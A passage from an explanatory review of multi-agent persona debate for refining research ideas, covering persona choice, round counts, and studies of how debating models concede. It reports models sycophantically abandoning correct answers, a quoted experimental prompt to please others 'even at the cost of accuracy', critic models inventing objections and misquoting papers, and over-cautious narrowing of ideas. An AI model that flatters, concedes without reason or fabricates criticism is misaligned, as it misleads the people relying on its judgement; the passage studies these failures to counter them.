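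Surprisingly, the persona of a retired politician was a better source of fitness ideas than that of the founder of Lululemon. Deng and colleagues' explanation is that a persona cues the model to draw on a particular region of what it has learned, and famous innovators lead to neighbouring regions because they tend to appear together in the training text. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the advantage of ordinary personas shrank but did not reverse. Without a persona, that model's first ideas were even more alike than GPT-4o's, which makes varied personas more useful at the start.

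The persona also stays in the context, which made ideas within one session more repetitive. Asking the model for short titles, then telling it to make them more different before expanding them, reduced the repetition.

Straub, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming*, compared pairs of professions by having two GPT-4.1 agents brainstorm about how technology could improve medical training. When the agents worked separately, a doctor and a virtual-reality engineer produced clearly different ideas, with a cluster purity of 0.74, where 1 means the two agents' ideas fall into separate clusters. A doctor and a nurse scored 0.50 and two generalists 0.53, so their ideas were thoroughly mixed.

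Personas can produce different ideas without producing a wide range of them. The generalists' ideas were spread more widely across themes (2.73 to 3.18 on Straub and colleagues' measure) than those of the doctor and the engineer (2.33 to 2.62), but there were also ten possible themes for the generalists' ideas and only eight for the other pair's. GPT-5 graders gave the doctor and engineer higher marks for novelty and depth, but two of the four graders were playing a doctor and a virtual-reality engineer. The whole study also used only one question.

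Chen and colleagues tested whole teams, with 1,000 proposals for each type. One of their model judges gave a single agent an overall score of 7.75, an interdisciplinary team 8.52, a team of mixed seniority 8.48 and a team of only early-career researchers 7.73. Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity helps only when there is expertise to build on.

That reading goes too far, because every team member was the same model, DeepSeek-V3, so the early-career researchers knew as much as the professors. Their instructions made the model write like a junior, with less novelty (7.36, against 7.56 for the single agent) and slightly more workable plans. The result supports only the narrower lesson that neither the proposer nor the critic should have a persona that implies inexperience. The rubric also gives credit for integrating diverse perspectives, and the interdisciplinary team made its largest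 gain on that criterion. Two graduate students preferred the multi-agent proposal to the single-agent one in 87.5% of 40 blinded pairs, but they didn't compare different types of team.

Expert personas do little to improve accuracy on questions with checkable answers. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with long profiles of scientific professions, typically about 2,500 words each. Over nine sets of science questions, the matching profile changed accuracy by −0.6 percentage points on average (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2) and made each answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. A profile from an unrelated field did about as well as the matching one, and so did the profile's opening sentence alone. Kassis works for the organisation that wrote the profiles, so the result runs against the author's interest.

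On 60 bioinformatics problems that required tools, agents with the profile solved 46.7%, while agents without it solved 56.7%. Much of that gap came from agents running out of tokens or time, since the model has to reread the profile at every turn. This is a good reason to keep a persona to one sentence, although none of these results cover open-ended idea generation, where a change in the topics the model raises might matter more than accuracy.

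### Personas that add only attitude

The enthusiast and the sceptic differ in attitude, and none of these studies isolates the effect of attitude. It changes how the model uses facts and comparisons, for example to defend a claim or to look for its flaws, whereas an expert persona changes which ones the model is likely to bring up.

In the invented example about reworded questions, a sceptical linguist would be more likely to notice that rewording can change a question's meaning (objection 2). A sceptical statistician would be more likely to ask whether simple repetition works just as well (objection 4). A sceptic with no specified field may fall back on complaints that apply to any study.

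It makes sense to keep the opposed attitudes and add a field to each, as in "You are a statistician who doubts that this idea will work." The support for this is indirect. Ueda and colleagues' specialist critic had the highest Precision@10, but it was a specialist in physics, chemistry, biology, finance or psychology, and the ideas were about language models. A critic from the field that the idea depends on might do better or worse. How readily each side should agree is a separate setting.

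An easy way to test whether a sceptical attitude improves the objections is to give the same expert critic the same idea twice, in separate contexts, once with the sentence about doubt and once without. Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which list then compares the two lists of objections. If the lists are equally good over ten or so ideas, the prompt doesn't need the sentence about doubt.

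### Default settings

The defaults below are for refining one idea with one model. Someone who wants a pool of ideas should add starting points before adding rounds.

| Setting | Default | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Two, or fewer if the sceptic has no serious objection left. Run a third only to settle a specific objection. | Moderate that gains shrink after the first revision (*HLER*, Chen and colleagues). Weak for the exact number. |
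| Critics per round | One | Weak. Extra critics added a little variety and no judged quality (Ueda and colleagues). |
| Sceptic's field | One sentence naming an experienced specialist in whatever the idea depends on most | Weak. The advantage in Ueda and colleagues is within the range of chance. |
| Enthusiast's field | The field of the problem. For several first ideas, use a different persona for each, in separate contexts. | Moderate for variety (Deng and colleagues). None that the best idea improves. |
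| Opposed attitudes | Keep them, but test them as described above | None from a direct comparison on research ideas. |
| Long professional profiles | Leave them out | Good for questions with checkable answers (Kassis). None for open-ended ideas. |
| Temperature | The provider's default, and no higher than 1. If the sceptic's objections wander off the subject, try 0.5 for that role. | Moderate for the upper limit (Terwiesch and colleagues, Deng and colleagues). Weak for a lower setting for the sceptic (Abdali and colleagues). |
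| Temperature schedule | Fixed | Weak. Neither schedule won on reasoning tasks, and Abdali and colleagues did not test the difference statistically for ideas. |

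## When one side gives in too easily

In the invented example, the enthusiast rebutted the sceptic's last objection by pointing out that the problem statement already excluded questions with several correct answers. A sycophantic enthusiast might have accepted the objection just to reach agreement, and used one of its two remaining model calls on a filter for questions that could never come up.

The sceptic can give in too. Suppose the enthusiast had responded to objection 4 (that repeating the question might work as well) by giving the method a grander name and adding a paragraph on the importance of wording. If the sceptic had then praised the improvement, it would have dropped the most important of the six objections without getting an answer. This is hard to notice because a successful debate also ends with a satisfied critic.

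### Good and bad reasons to give in

Developers train chat models partly by having people rate or compare responses, then making the kinds they prefer more likely. Since people often like others to agree with them, this can teach a model to agree. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) offers this explanation for concessions between models, although it comes from research on how models treat their users. In many set-ups, though, a debate partner's message reaches the model in the same form as a user's would.

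A debate between two personas of one model may be especially prone to this problem. Yao and colleagues had a model rate how sycophantic debaters were. It rated copies of the same model as more sycophantic than groups of different models, and pairs as more sycophantic than groups of three.

Still, a debate in which nobody gives way cannot improve an idea. Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report a justified concession in *DISCERN*, a benchmark in which models propose biological hypotheses from a file of evidence and defend them over three rounds against three other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed a hypothesis about the gene DUSP4 that relied on two chemical signals occurring together at the gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA where cells start to read the gene. The reviewers pointed out that one measurement covered a much broader region than the other, so the data could not show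 that the signals overlapped there. DeepSeek narrowed its claim and proposed an experiment to test for the overlap. Its final score was 95.7 out of 100.

The objection raised a fact about the data that the hypothesis didn't account for, and the revision changed only the parts that fact affected. This suggests that a concession is justified if someone who hadn't seen the debate would make the same change after reading the objection.

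Huang and colleagues found that models differ widely in how readily they concede. DeepSeek V4 Pro conceded at least one point on five of its hypotheses (41.7%), and Claude Opus 5 on one (5.9%). Yet they scored similarly for responding to criticism, at 78 and 73 out of 100, so how often a model concedes is a poor predictor of how well it revises.

### The disagreement collapse rate

Yao and colleagues measured how often debate fails to spread a correct answer. They sort debates into four states according to whether the debaters agree and whether anyone is right:

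| | Someone is right | Everyone is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | Positive agreement (PA) | Negative agreement (NA) |
| They disagree | Positive disagreement (PD) | Negative disagreement (ND) |

The disagreement collapse rate covers only debates that begin in positive disagreement. It is the share of them that do not end in positive agreement:

collapse rate = (NA + ND + PD) / PD₀

Here PD₀ is the number of debates that began in positive disagreement, and the terms in brackets count how those same debates ended.

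Suppose two debaters begin with one right and one wrong answer on each of 20 questions. By the end, both are right on 8. They share a wrong answer on 5, give different wrong answers on 1, and still disagree with one of them right on 6. The collapse rate is (5 + 1 + 6) / 20 = 60%. But in only 6 of the 12 collapsed debates did both debaters end up wrong. In the other 6, one debater still had the right answer but had not persuaded the other. A high collapse rate can therefore reflect stubbornness as well as sycophancy.

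The main tests used 1,000 questions from MMLU Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and the questions in CommonsenseQA, which concern everyday reasoning. In open debate, the debaters read one another's answers and responded for five rounds. In the other version, a judge (also Qwen3-32B) read the debate and had to choose one debater's answer. The results for copies of Qwen3-32B were as follows, with collapse rates in brackets:

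| Test | One copy alone | Two copies, open debate | Two copies and a judge | Three copies, open debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 66.46% | 66.60% (62.67%) | 71.10% (45.78%) | 72.10% (31.66%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.50% | 83.62% (81.71%) | 86.65% (41.27%) | 85.59% (43.36%) |

Open debate between two copies of the model made almost no difference on MMLU Pro and lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Adding a judge raised accuracy on both and lowered the collapse rate, but part of that drop is automatic because a debate with a judge cannot end in disagreement. Choosing randomly between the two initial answers would give a collapse rate of about 50%, and the judge did only slightly better. The accuracy gain is therefore stronger evidence that having a final decision helps than that the judge weighs arguments well.

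To test whether sycophancy caused the collapses, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score each debater from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). Across the CommonsenseQA set-ups, these scores correlated strongly (r = 0.90) with how often debaters abandoned correct answers. For judges, the correlation between sycophancy and collapse was 0.64.

The debaters' correlation is less impressive than it looks because the two measures overlap through how they are defined. The scorer is prompted to judge whether a debater changed its response to match the others without independent reasoning, and a debater that drops a correct answer for its partner's wrong one will often appear to have done this.

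### How agreeable each side should be

Yao and colleagues also varied the debaters' agreeableness with eight prompts. In paraphrase, they tell the debater to:

1. Put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing.
2. Be polite and try to understand the other view, without compromising on facts.
3. Be diplomatic and acknowledge the other view, even when giving different information.
4. Be supportive and respectful, while staying reasonably accurate.
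5. Look for common ground and encourage the other's ideas, while staying generally accurate.
6. Put being positive and affirming first, but try to be accurate.
7. Make the other agents feel good about their ideas, and add information gently.
8. Please the other agents and say what they want to hear, even at the cost of accuracy.

A debater at level 1 is called a "troublemaker" and one at level 8 a "peacemaker". The first label is a little misleading because the prompt allows the debater to disagree but doesn't require it, so a troublemaker is milder than a sceptic whose job is to object.

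Overall, the worst pairs tended to be two highly agreeable debaters, and the best tended to combine a peacemaker with a troublemaker. This is some encouragement for pairing an enthusiast with a sceptic, though the effect was tiny when both debaters were the same model. Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored between 81.98% and 83.87% on CommonsenseQA across 45 combinations. The top score may partly reflect luck, since it was the best of 45, and it was only a quarter of a point above the debate without special prompts and still below the 85.50% that one copy achieved alone.

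Agreeableness mattered more when Qwen debated Llama 3.3-70B, where the best and worst pairs differed by 5.9 points on MMLU Pro. But mixed pairs did not always do best. On CommonsenseQA, these two models did best when both were troublemakers.

The older experiment seems to suggest the opposite, because agreement helped on medical questions, though not on counter-intuitive arithmetic. Smit and colleagues told the opposing debater in Liang and colleagues' method that "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". With GPT-3.5 on medical licensing questions, raising X improved accuracy by about 15%. Setting X to 90% took the method from the worst they tested to the best. That setting also worked with GPT-4, but not with Mixtral 8x7B.

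The two results are compatible because the experiments started with debaters that had opposite tendencies. Smit and colleagues started with a debater instructed to disagree even when the first answer was right, and on average its debates ended with worse answers than they began with. Making it agree more reduced its bad objections. Yao and colleagues started with ordinary assistants, which already tend to agree, and made some of them even more agreeable.

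The best balance depends on how often the first answer is right. If it is right 60% of the time, a critic that always prevails will spoil 60% of the answers and can correct at most 40%. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for research ideas. An instruction to concede a fixed percentage of the time would suit them poorly anyway, because the decision should depend on the objection.

### What makes debaters change their minds

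In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three small models debate for two rounds, and more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On CommonsenseQA, three copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.0% when they voted on their first answers and 58.6% after debating, while the score for three copies of GPT-4o-mini barely changed. Debaters were most likely to drop a correct answer when nobody else in the group shared it, as is always the case for an enthusiast facing a single sceptic.

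A model sometimes changes its answer without being influenced by its partner. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer MMLU Pro questions. When the copies disagreed, each answered again under three conditions: without seeing the others' answers, after seeing only their answers, and after seeing their reasoning too. Even when the copies couldn't see each other's answers, 37% of the answers changed.

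Among the answers that had held steady in that condition, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer when the model saw the answers without any reasoning. This switching did slightly more good than harm, even though it looks like pure conformity. Of the 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The choice of models may explain why Wynn and colleagues found more harm than good, because following the others helps only if they are often right.

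Speaking order also matters. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had one strong model debate two copies of a weaker one, speaking in turn for four rounds. On questions where the two sides started with different answers and the debate settled on one of them, the strong model's answer prevailed 79.84% of the time when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.78% when the strong model spoke first and 66.43% when it spoke last.

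The enthusiast always speaks first, so this bias could protect the original idea from good objections. But the bias may not apply when there are only two speakers. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect. They disagreed on about a quarter of the questions of the hardest type, and in most of these disputes the opponent convinced the first speaker.

All these experiments use questions with known answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) comes closer to research ideas by using 50 survey questions with no correct answer, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Two or three models gave their opinions and then debated, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

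Tone had a large effect on how much agreement the replies expressed. In debates between two copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, 92.3% of friendly replies reported strong agreement with the other side, compared with 16.7% of hostile ones. Most of the hostile replies still leaned towards agreement. But across all the set-ups, 92.2–96.6% of final choices were the same as the initial ones.

In another test with different models, Qian secretly instructed some debaters to oppose their partner's central conclusion. The partners changed their choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. A more hostile sceptic may therefore change a debate's tone much more than its result.

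The models rarely changed their answers, which seems to contradict the collapses that Yao and colleagues found. This is probably partly because the collapse rate covers only questions on which the debaters disagree at first, while Qian counted every question. Copies of one model often start with the same opinion, so neither side has anything to concede. Some of the rare changes were also well justified. In one exchange, GPT-5.6 Terra changed its choice after its partner pointed out how people would ordinarily understand the survey question, a point missing from Terra's own reasoning.

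### Logging what happens to each objection

Without an answer key, nobody can say for certain that a concession made an idea worse. It is still possible to check whether the concession had a reason. The easiest way is to keep a log with one line per objection, and to give each one of four labels:

- "Fixed" means that the idea changed and the objection no longer applies to the new text.
- "Rebutted" means that the idea stayed the same and the enthusiast gave a reason that addresses the objection.
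- "Conceded without reason" means that the enthusiast changed or weakened the idea although the objection did not call for it.
- "Dropped" means that the objection disappeared without an answer, either because the enthusiast skipped it or because the sceptic stopped pressing it.

The table below lists the six objections from the invented example. The last column shows how each one might have gone if one side had given in.

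| Objection | What the enthusiast did | Label | If one side had given in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The method misses errors that the model makes consistently | Limited the claim to unstable errors | Fixed | The enthusiast abandons the whole method: conceded without reason |
| 2. Rewording can change the question | Added a check that the meaning stays the same | Fixed, if the check works | The enthusiast promises to reword carefully and the sceptic is satisfied: dropped |
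| 3. Two names for one answer look like a disagreement | Added a check that compares meanings | Fixed, if the check works | The enthusiast restricts the study to yes-or-no questions: conceded without reason |
| 4. Repeating the question might work as well | Argued that rewording also exposes answers that depend on phrasing | Rebutted | The sceptic praises the argument and no longer asks for the comparison: dropped |
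| 5. The same model makes both checks | Added a human check of 200 cases | Fixed in the plan, with the result unknown | The enthusiast removes both checks: conceded without reason |
| 6. Some questions have several correct answers | Pointed to the problem statement | Rebutted | The enthusiast adds a needless filter: conceded without reason |

Objection 4 is marked "rebutted" in the log but "open" in the moderator's list because the log records how the debaters behaved, while the list records whether each question is settled.

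A person or a fresh call to the model should fill in the log, rather than either debater. The fresh call should be given the objection, the reply, and the idea before and after the revision. For every objection labelled "fixed", the log should include the passage that changed. If the only changes are a new name and some reassuring sentences, the revision was cosmetic.

*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a formal language for scientific arguments that keeps a similar record. It records a paper, its reviews and the authors' rebuttal as successive versions of one dispute. If the authors do not defend a claim that a reviewer has defeated, it stays defeated. Readers can check why each claim's status changed.

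In the paper-reviewing system of *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026), reviewers label each other's comments "agreement", "needs-improvement" or "disagreement", and must justify the last two. The reviewer who wrote each comment then keeps, revises or withdraws it. This rule is poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because reviewers can agree without giving a reason. In a debate about an idea, both sides should have to explain why they agree.

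One debate produces too few objections to reveal a pattern, but ten debates might produce fifty. If very few of those are "dropped" or "conceded without reason", the user can leave the prompts alone. Two further tests can help to interpret the log:

- Add a false objection to the sceptic's list, such as one that contradicts the problem statement, and see whether the enthusiast accepts it.
- Ask the enthusiast to reconsider the idea without showing it any objections. If it makes the same change anyway, the sceptic's pressure was not the cause.

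Hao and colleagues found that the wording of the second request affected how often GPT-4o changed its answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed 8.8% of them after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider.

### Countermeasures

Stopping early has the most support. Yao and colleagues found that debaters became more sycophantic after the first round, and recommend two or three rounds at most. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), which concerns reviews of finished work, reports that a second review in sequence gave worse results than stopping after one, whatever extra information the reviewer received. It recommends using spare computing for independent reviews instead.

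*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds evidence from debates meant to help a judge assess an answer. Where debate helped, the whole gain came from the critic's first message, and judges reached the same verdict with or without the later rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. None of this work tests debates about research ideas, but all of it is consistent with a default of two rounds.

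The results with a judge also support having a moderator make the final decision. Yao and colleagues found that the judge's agreeableness made little difference, so the moderator's prompt probably doesn't need to warn against it.

Making a debater less agreeable is risky. When the strong model spoke last, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.64 percentage points by making it less agreeable, and lowered accuracy by 5.13 points by making it more agreeable. Making the weaker models less agreeable lowered accuracy by 2.42 points. Firmness therefore helped only the side that was more often right. When one model plays both roles, neither role is more capable, so there is no obvious way to choose which one to make firmer. It is safer to keep words such as "supportive" and "cooperative" out of both prompts.

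Telling a model to care about being right seems to do little. Wynn and colleagues told debaters that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases increased them. The line in the enthusiast's prompt about not giving up a point just to reach agreement is worth keeping, but nobody should rely on it. Discouraging all changes doesn't solve the problem either. Hao and colleagues made debaters less likely to adopt one another's answers, which suppressed good changes along with bad ones and had no detectable effect on accuracy.

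A more selective approach is to make each side give its reason for agreeing. The enthusiast's prompt could include:

> For every REVISE, name the fact or argument in the objection that makes the change necessary. If you cannot name one, write REBUT or say what evidence would settle the matter.

And the sceptic's:

> Before you treat an earlier objection as answered, quote the new text or argument that answers it. If there is none, raise the objection again.

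These additions are untested, and a model can always invent a reason. But the person keeping the log can see a bad reason in the transcript and challenge it.

The separate contexts recommended earlier should help too. *Discuss More, Comment Less* uses independent first reviews in the same way, to reduce conformity.

Qian goes further and suggests giving debaters different information or tools, because models that share a context rarely add new information to the debate. For example, the sceptic could receive several papers that the enthusiast has not seen. Nobody appears to have tested this on research ideas, but it would give the enthusiast better reasons to change its position, and it might expose some of the errors that both roles share.

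## Shared blind spots, invented objections and over-cautious ideas

A debate can fail even if neither side gives in too easily. Both roles may lack the same knowledge, or the sceptic may object to things that are not faults. The enthusiast may answer good objections by making the idea dull, and both sides may start repeating themselves.

### Shared blind spots

One model plays both roles, so the sceptic has the same gaps in knowledge as the enthusiast. If the chemist's battery coating reacts with a common electrolyte and the model never learned this, telling it to be sceptical won't produce that objection.

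Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, report figures that show how often copies of a model fail together. They gave ten copies of a small model, with no personas, the same problems, including some from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B solved 25.6% of the GSM-Hard problems in one attempt. If the copies' failures were independent and every problem equally hard, all ten would fail on about 5% of them. In the first round, before the copies saw one another's work, all ten failed on 60.3%. The low temperature (0.4) probably made the copies more alike, but the result is still relevant to persona debate, where the sceptic is a copy of the same model as the enthusiast.

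The main experiment tested whether discussion helps. The copies revised their answers twice, under one of three conditions, and the most common final answer counted as the team's:

- In debate, each copy saw its own last answer and the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine.
- In self-correction, each copy saw only its own last answer.
- In the noise condition, each copy saw reasoning about unrelated problems, to separate the effect of relevant arguments from that of a longer prompt.

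The second test, MMLU-Hard, consists of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Model | One copy, one attempt | Debate | Noise | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
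| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Having the model review its answer clearly helped in most cases, but showing it other copies' arguments added no further benefit.

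Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways in which debate failed. In "sycophantic conformity", copies adopted the most common answer from the previous round, at a rate of up to 85.5%. In "contextual fragility", reading other copies' work disrupted correct reasoning, and Ministral abandoned 70.0% of its correct answers on GSM-Hard. In "consensus collapse", the vote discarded a correct answer that at least one copy still had. A selector that always picked the correct answer when a copy had it would have scored up to 32.3 percentage points higher than the vote.

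In all three failures, the model doesn't use knowledge it has, so they add to the errors caused by blind spots. They are also another reason to save the first idea. For 96% of the GSM-Hard problems that Ministral solved by self-correction but not by debate, at least one copy had the right answer in the first round.

The experiment had no sceptic, so it didn't test whether opposed roles would fail in the same way. Bertalanič and Fortuna argue that different prompts would change the copies' style without making their errors differ, but they call this speculative.

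### Why debate may not raise accuracy on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, offer a mathematical explanation for results like these. In their model, each debater gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights. The argument has four steps:

1. A debater puts weight a on the correct answer, out of a total weight A. Its chance of answering correctly is p = a/A.
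2. Everyone answers. The debater reads n answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.
3. If the debaters it reads have an average chance p of being right, then on average np of the answers are correct.
4. The debater's expected new chance of being right is (a + np)/(A + n). Since a = pA, this equals p(A + n)/(A + n), which is p again.

Suppose two debaters each put a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Both answer correctly 36% of the time, which raises their chance to 5/7, or 71%. Exactly one is correct 48% of the time, which lowers it to 57%, and both are wrong 16% of the time, which lowers it to 43%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by how often they occur, is still 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning that any one debate may help or harm, but the expected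 value doesn't change.

Step 2 assumes that right and wrong answers have equal influence, regardless of the quality of the arguments for or against them. An informative critic would make this assumption false. If good objections halved the weight of wrong answers, the average in the example would rise to about 63%. It would not rise if the critic attacked right and wrong answers equally hard.

Later papers have worked out versions of this exception. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), accuracy tends to rise if each debater's private critique of the discussion tends to favour the correct answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), accuracy also tends to rise if debaters are more confident when they are right and give more weight to each other's confident answers. It may be hard to meet this second condition by asking a model how sure it is. After debating GSM-Hard problems, Bertalanič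 and Fortuna's Qwen copies reported 97.9% confidence on average, but only 56.1% of their answers were right. Copies with correct answers were only 2.4 percentage points more confident than the others.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), under which one response that fits the truth well raises the expected accuracy of the next round. The two theorems start from different assumptions, and the main question is whether the truth is more persuasive than error. The answer seems to depend on the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gained little more from debate than a vote would give, while Qwen3-4B gained over several rounds.

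Choi and colleagues' experiments mostly fit their theory. Across seven sets of questions, a majority vote among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% with no discussion, while the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. The copies' individual accuracy barely changed between rounds on most tests, although on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which is not expected under a martingale. When the researchers used the answer key to lock in every correct answer as soon as it appeared, debate reached 82–84%. Nobody could do this in practice, but it indicates how much debaters could gain from a reliable outside signal.

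They also gave the copies different professions. The best debate then scored 84.2% on medical questions and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, the vote still scored clearly higher, with 93.7% against 89.0%.

Majority voting cannot choose among five different research proposals. Here too, a sceptic helps only if its objections are stronger against bad ideas than against good ones. To make such objections, it often needs information that the enthusiast lacks.

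A shared blind spot is hard to spot in a transcript because neither persona raises the objection. The best sign of one is a factual claim that the idea depends on but that neither side has questioned or supported with a source. The user can list these claims after the first round and look up the two or three that matter most. Letting the sceptic search the literature also helps, and it made a large difference to Co-Scientist's judgements of novelty. The user can also choose a different model as the critic, although reviews by different models still overlap a good deal.

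### Invented objections

A model told to find faults will usually report some, even when there are none. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) provides the best available estimate of how many of these reported faults are real. It uses Claude Opus 4.6 in every role of a debate about the limitations of published machine-learning papers. Sceptics raise concerns, and an advocate replies to each as the paper's authors would. The sceptic then revises or withdraws the concern, and a moderator rules on it.

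For 100 papers, the researchers compared the results with limitations that human reviewers or later papers had pointed out but the original authors had not acknowledged. They used a model to judge which ones matched.

| Method | Objections that matched a known limitation | Known limitations found in the first ten objections | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for limitations | 14.4% | 18.6% | $0.05 |
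| One sceptic, one call, no debate | 22.5% | 32.6% | $0.08 |
| One general sceptic against an advocate | 24.0% | 7.6% | $0.48 |
| Five specialist sceptics, each against an advocate | 40.3% | 36.1% | $2.40 |

The setup in the third row is closest to an enthusiast debating a sceptic. After the debate, the sceptic's objections were hardly more likely to match known limitations than those from a single call, at six times the cost. The debate also found far fewer of the known limitations, partly because it could raise at most three objections per paper, compared with ten for the single call. Most of the gain in the last row therefore seems to come from the specialists, not from the exchange with the advocate.

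Objections that matched no recorded limitation could still be valid. The researchers checked 100 of these from the full system and judged 40% to be real but more specific than the recorded limitation, 27% to be plausible points that nobody had recorded, 20% to be repeats of something the paper already admitted, and 13% to be wrong. Some of the wrong ones included numbers that were not in the paper, or claims that comparisons were missing when they were in its supplementary tables. If the sample is typical, about 8% of all the system's objections were wrong and 12% were redundant. However, the researchers were judging their own system, and they did not run this check on the single general sceptic.

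A final review did little to remove the bad objections. When prompted to consider each surviving objection from all five specialists' perspectives, the model rejected only 2 of 908. The researchers think this is because the debates had already filtered out invalid claims, but when they checked, they found that wrong and redundant objections remained. A moderator running on the same model is probably no better at spotting invented objections.

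When the moderator could pursue follow-up concerns one level deeper, the share of objections that matched a known limitation fell from 40.3% to 22.1%, while the share of known limitations found rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Some of this fall comes from the scoring, because each known limitation could match only one objection, so duplicates counted as unmatched. Still, a user who has to answer every objection must spend time on duplicates too.

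The quotations are the easiest thing to check. Only 61.6% of those in the full system's output appeared word for word in the paper, compared with 78.2% for the single sceptic. The researchers attribute this to paraphrases that combine several passages. Even so, readers have good reason to distrust an objection if a text search cannot find the passage it quotes.

Letting sceptics report no serious fault is a partial remedy for invented objections. *Tree-of-Concerns* told its sceptics to leave the evidence blank if they had no concrete concern, and 13.6% of the debates ended without a valid objection. In one, the sceptic assigned to theory conceded that a paper on audio synthesis had no proofs to criticise. Declining to object is easy in such a case, but may be harder for a general sceptic faced with a sound idea.

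The user can test whether the sceptic invents objections by giving it a study whose results others have replicated, with the results removed and the plan rewritten as a proposal. If the sceptic raises as many objections as it did to the new idea, and they look as damaging, then their number and tone don't indicate how good the new idea is. The model may recognise a famous study, so an obscure one is better.

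### Over-cautious ideas

Even valid objections can damage an idea. The newest part of a proposal usually attracts the most objections because it lacks evidence. The enthusiast can answer many of them by narrowing the claim or substituting a familiar method. Each change makes the idea easier to defend, but after a few rounds there may be little new left in it.

In the invented example, the enthusiast could have settled the objection about repetition by dropping the rewording and asking the model the same question several times. The new plan would take less work and avoid the risk that rewording changes the question, but it would no longer contain the original idea.

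Novelty and feasibility trade off in at least one idea generator. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes LDC, a model trained to write research ideas, which has adjustable controls for both qualities. Increasing the novelty control from 1.0 to 4.0 raised the novelty score from 6.4 to 7.3 and lowered the feasibility score from 6.1 to 4.9. But this was a deliberate adjustment, so it does not show that criticism makes ideas more feasible and less novel.

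No study appears to have directly measured how much novelty an idea loses under repeated criticism. The nearest evidence offers little support for the worry that criticism makes ideas over-cautious. In Chen and colleagues' work, longer discussions made proposals slightly more novel and slightly less workable, the opposite of what over-caution would produce. In a study of *LitPivot* (2026), a tool that critiques ideas against related papers, 17 researchers rated their own ideas before and after revising them. Their novelty ratings rose by 2.29 points with the tool and 0.47 with a baseline, while the difference in feasibility was not significant.

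These results come from cooperative agents and from people using a literature tool, and people may be better than a model at keeping the interesting part of an idea. The kind of objection the critic raises probably matters too. Objecting that an idea has already been done pushes it towards novelty, while objecting that it may not work pushes it towards safety. Ueda and colleagues' critic, with its two-month limit, leaned towards safety.

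The user can spot over-caution by comparing each version's one-sentence central claim. Phrases such as "in some cases" and "may help to" are a warning if they accumulate without a specific objection to justify each one. A more serious sign is a final claim that a specialist would have accepted before reading the proposal.

One remedy is to direct the two kinds of criticism at different parts of the text. LDC emphasises novelty when the model writes the method and feasibility when it writes the experiment plan. In a debate, the enthusiast could try to answer a doubt about feasibility by changing the experiment, and narrow the claim only if the objection shows it is false or untestable. The sceptic should also compare the idea with earlier work in every round. *AI for Auto-Research* describes SciMON, a system that repeats this comparison to avoid shallow ideas. If the bold and cautious versions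 both seem worth pursuing, the moderator can keep both.

### Repeated arguments

Later rounds may add text without adding arguments. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, measured this in eight-turn debates on 71 topics between GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Another model broke each turn into separate claims. The repetition score for a claim c is its similarity to the closest claim from any earlier turn:

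r(c) = max cos(z(c), z(c′))

Here c′ ranges over the earlier claims, z(c) is the embedding of c, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A turn's score is the average over its claims.

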